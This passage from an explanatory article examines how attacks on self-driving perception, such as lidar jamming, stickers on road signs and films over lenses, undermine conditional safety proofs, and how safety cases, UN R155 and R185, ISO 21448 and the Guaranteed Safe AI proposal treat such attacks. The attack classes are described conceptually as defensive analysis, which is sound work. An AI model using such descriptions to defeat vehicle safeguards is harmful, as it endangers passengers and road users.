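3. It compares the prediction with the real scan, leaving out one sector at a time in case an attacker has falsified it.
4. It discards the estimates that disagree with the lidar.
5. It chooses a command close to what the controller would do for each remaining estimate, and uses a barrier function to ensure that the command is safe with a chosen probability.

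In a simulated delivery flight through a city, the drone avoided the obstacles, while one with an ordinary controller crashed.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker can falsify only an 8° sector of the scan, which is 2.8 m wide at a distance of 20 m. That limit came from experiments with the lidar attacks of the time. Later attacks removed almost all points across an angle ten times as large. The theorem is still correct, but attackers can now exceed the limit it assumes.

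The method relies on a map, so it also works only with known obstacles. The software treats any difference between the map and the scan as an error in the position estimate or an attack. A pedestrian would also cause such a difference, so a car couldn't simply discard the sector.

A safety filter can account for several possible estimates at once. If two range sensors report 40 m and 60 m and either may be false, the filter can reject any command that isn't safe at both distances. Rober and colleagues cite two defences by Tan and colleagues that use control barrier functions against spoofed sensors in linear systems. The more recent, *Secure safety filter* (2025), is aimed at flight control. This approach suits flight better than road traffic because an aircraft's own position, speed and attitude follow known dynamics, unlike a pedestrian's movements.

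### When one attack reaches several sensors

The limit on the number of false sensors is useful only if falsifying one more is hard. Three identical cameras will probably all misread the same sticker, so for this attack they count as one. A stereo camera also counts as one, because a striped pattern misleads it through both lenses.

Different kinds of sensors are a better choice than several of the same kind, but light-bending films, mirrors and combined infrared and lidar attacks can affect more than one kind. A designer therefore has to count the sensors that each attack could reach.

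The table compares the three limits on the attacker.

| Assumed limit | What the proof establishes | Main cost | Physical attacks outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input value changes by at most ε | a set that contains the true state, or an error bound with a stated probability | wider bounds, and verification of the network | visible stickers, strong light, added or missing lidar points |
| Changes stay within one small square | the right label for every patch that fits | hundreds of classifications per picture, and no certificate for many pictures | larger or multiple patches, ring patterns, false signs, films over the lens |
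| At most s sensors are false | an error no larger than that of the honest sensors | several independent sensors for the same quantity | films, mirrors and combined attacks that reach more than s sensors |

For attacks on distance measurements, the limit on the number of attacked sensors seems the most realistic, because it allows a false reading of any size. Jamming a lidar or projecting stripes for a stereo camera usually exceeds both ε and the area of a small patch, but may leave a radar unaffected. Sign reading is harder to protect this way, because cameras are usually a car's only source of sign information besides the map.

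A designer can also combine these assumptions. If each of three range sensors has an error bound of 1.84 m that allows for changes of up to ε, their median stays within 1.84 m of the true range even when an attacker falsifies one sensor completely and disturbs the other two by up to ε.

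## What a safety case can claim from a conditional proof

A proof that assumes a limit on the attacker can't show that real attackers will stay within it. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, and engineers can present it in a *safety case*, which the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

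A conditional proof is one step in a safety case. If the proof is correct, its conclusion is as certain as its premises taken together, so each premise needs its own evidence.

### An argument for the braking car

The car in the braking example needs 26.25 m to stop and brakes when the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 27.25 m. Its safety case might contain this argument:

1. The car drives at no more than 15 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² or more.
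2. The perception software reports every stationary obstacle in the lane before the car is within 26.25 m of it, and keeps reporting it.
3. The perception error stays within γ = 1 m.
4. If statements 1 to 3 hold, the controller reacts at a true distance of at least 26.25 m, and the car stops in time.
5. Therefore the car does not hit a stationary obstacle.

Statement 4 is the conditional proof, and anyone can check it with a calculator. The other work lies in supporting the premises:

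| Premise | Evidence for ordinary conditions | Further evidence for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, reaction and braking | track tests, including on wet roads | protection of the brake and engine software against intruders |
| Obstacles reported | the miss rate on representative drives | a limit on how many sensors an attacker can blind at once, and a safe rule for combining the rest |
| Error within γ | calibration runs that are exchangeable with future trips | a threat model, a bound derived from it, and reasons to think that attackers can't exceed its limits |

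For ordinary conditions, the designer can add up the premises' probabilities of failure. If each of the three premises fails on at most one trip in 100,000, the car hits a stationary obstacle on at most three trips in 100,000. This average can also include attacks if the designer can put an upper limit on the fraction of trips attacked.

A claim about trips under attack needs the evidence in the last column. Such a claim might read, "The car does not hit a stationary obstacle as long as an attacker falsifies at most one of its three range sensors." If that evidence is missing, statement 5 should cover only trips without attacks.

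An argument of this form doesn't work for some cars. If a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, there may be no separate distance estimate for γ to limit. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a Japanese proposal from October 2026 for regulating such systems. One concern in the proposal is that people can see little of how these systems reach decisions.

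### Which rules cover an altered road sign

Different rules apply to ordinary errors and to attacks. The main standard for ordinary errors is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards from a poor specification or limited performance, such as when a car fails to detect an obstacle in low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. ISO is revising the standard, and the new version's listed scope has the same exclusions.

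The binding text on attacks is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), issued by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Before an authority approves a new type of vehicle under it, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and protect the vehicle against the risks it finds. *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the car-security company VicOne, describes ISO/SAE 21434 as the engineering standard widely used to meet these requirements. The regulation mentions that standard only in a footnote, as an example of what the authority's staff should know about.

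Neither ISO 21448's published scope nor Regulation 155's list of threats mentions a sticker on a public road sign, which touches no part of the vehicle. One can read the regulation in two ways:

- On a narrow reading, the sticker is outside it, because the regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". The misread sign might then count as limited performance under ISO 21448, unless the exclusion of deliberate actions applies.
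- On a broad reading, the sticker is inside it. The regulation defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a perception map that misreads altered signs has one. Manufacturers also have to consider "any other relevant risk" besides the listed threats.

The broad reading seems better, since the harm to passengers doesn't depend on whether the attacker touched the car. But it lets the manufacturer decide whether the risk is relevant. A company's safety engineers could also treat stickers as a security problem while its security engineers treat them as a perception problem, so neither would supply the evidence.

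Other attacks are closer to the listed threats:

| Cause of the error | Nearest provision |
|---|---|
| Low sun or a faded sign | ISO 21448: limited performance |
| Sticker on a road sign | Regulation 155: "any other relevant risk" |
| Lidar jamming | Regulation 155: interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" |
| Film over a camera lens | Regulation 155: manipulation of the information that a sensor collects |
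| False satellite signals | Regulation 155: spoofing of messages |

Even UN R155 fits these attacks only loosely. UNECE's example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The regulation prescribes security controls for systems with remote access to counter interference with sensors, but these wouldn't stop a laser. If a listed measure is not sufficient, however, the manufacturer must find another. The regulation suggests comparing different sources of information to counter falsified driving data, which is closer to what a car needs against a jammed lidar. Regulators adopted new explanations and examples for spoofing in 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), but the examples still concern false messages rather than false scenes.

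### The new rules for automated driving

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are not yet in force. The binding version, draft Regulation 185, counts as adopted six months after a notice issued on 30 July unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object (United Nations, 2026), so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel version serves as a non-binding template for countries such as the United States and China.

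Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that both require a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The drafts also include cybersecurity requirements.

The rules could cover altered signs through the comparison with a human driver. Most people would still stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past is less safe at that junction than a careful driver. But if authorities compare averages over all trips, rare attacks will hardly affect the result. Authorities also check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers published sticker attacks on road signs in 2017, so a manufacturer could hardly call them unforeseeable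 today.

### How much is known about real attacks

Researchers carried out the attacks in the preceding sections, many of them in simulations, in laboratories or on private roads. These experiments show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries, and a safety case that includes attacks in its average needs that frequency.

Manufacturers' reports could eventually provide some evidence of how common attacks are, but a low number of reported attacks would be weak evidence that they are rare. UNECE requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks, keep data for analysing them, and report the results to the approving authority at least once a year. However, a sticker may leave no trace in the car's data except a misread sign that looks like an ordinary mistake. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on reporting for automated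 vehicles that defines a reportable incident partly by threats to the car's electronic control units, and altering a sign does not involve tampering with those units.

### Proving safety relative to a world model

The braking argument is a small case of a much more general proposal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees, built from three components:

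- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the car, the safe set is the specification, and the verifier's work includes calculating reachable sets. The car's dynamics, the bound γ and any limit on the attacker belong to the world model. A guarantee relative to a world model is therefore also conditional.

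The paper gives attackers as a reason not to rely on testing alone, because an attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Its world models can include attackers, and the one in its example about translating computer programs contains a threat model. In the self-driving car example, the world model contains road users, weather and the car's own components, but the paper lists no attacker. The paper's method for handling human behaviour that is too complex to predict would also suit an attacker. The model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to check them all. The GUARDIAN safety filter treats an attacker's changes in much the same way.

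*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a proposal to build systems from simple devices, including sensors, that come with proofs that they work as specified and with a protocol that reveals tampering. This would help against someone who alters a camera's software, but not against a sticker or a laser, because the proofs cover the device and not the light that reaches it. A lidar that works exactly as specified still measures the arrival time of an attacker's pulse.

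Dalrymple and colleagues also accept that a world model can be wrong, and want the guarantee to reflect this. They give a simple formula. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most μ at each step (the paper writes ε). If a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, it does so in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − μ)ⁿ

If μ is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, this gives about 96.5% for an hour of driving. As with γ, a value of μ measured on ordinary drives doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker can make the model wrong on purpose.

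Redundant sensors have a similar problem. The paper notes that if two components each fail at most once in n cases, and fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² cases. With n = 1,000, that is one in a million. A film that covers both a camera and a lidar can make them fail together, so the designer can't use the one-in-n² figure for attacked trips.

### The dispute over guarantees for physical systems

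*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names a post by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantial criticisms of the proposal. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to obtain sufficiently accurate models and data about the initial conditions. His second point applies directly to the car, because the proof depends on the distance to the obstacle, which perception has to measure, and an attacker can falsify that measurement.

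Despite the title of his talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write formally verified software, but he doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. The braking argument also needs both verification and other work, since verification can establish statement 4 but not the premise about perception error.

Martinez Suñe, who supports the approach, replies to Dickson that it doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. This is a good answer for ordinary errors, where calibration can supply the probability, but someone still has to justify the probability assigned to attacks.

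Another supporter, in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. A carmaker can make the premises easier to defend by choosing a lower speed or adding a radar, but it can't control what other people put on road signs.

When a safety guarantee is conditional, a runtime monitor is useful for checking its premises, although some attacks can hide a violation from the monitor. A sceptical commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

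The best argument for conditional proofs is that they show exactly what to defend. In the braking example, the limit is 1 m, so engineers can work out how accurate the sensors must be and which attacks matter. Dalrymple and colleagues also see a public benefit, because regulators can challenge assumptions that developers have to state. They also reply to critics that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the real world, whether or not anyone writes them down.

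The best argument against conditional proofs is that people easily drop the condition. "The car stops in time if the perception error stays within 1 m" becomes "the car has a formal proof of safety", which suggests protection against attacks that nobody has examined. A premise can also become false after publication. This happened to the delivery-drone guarantee of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues when lidar attacks exceeded its assumed limit, and rechecking the mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

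A safety case can reduce both risks if its main claim includes the premise and someone has a duty to recheck that premise. UNECE already imposes such a duty by requiring manufacturers to confirm at least once a year that their security measures still work. This helps against stickers on road signs only if the manufacturer counted them as a relevant risk and took measures against them.
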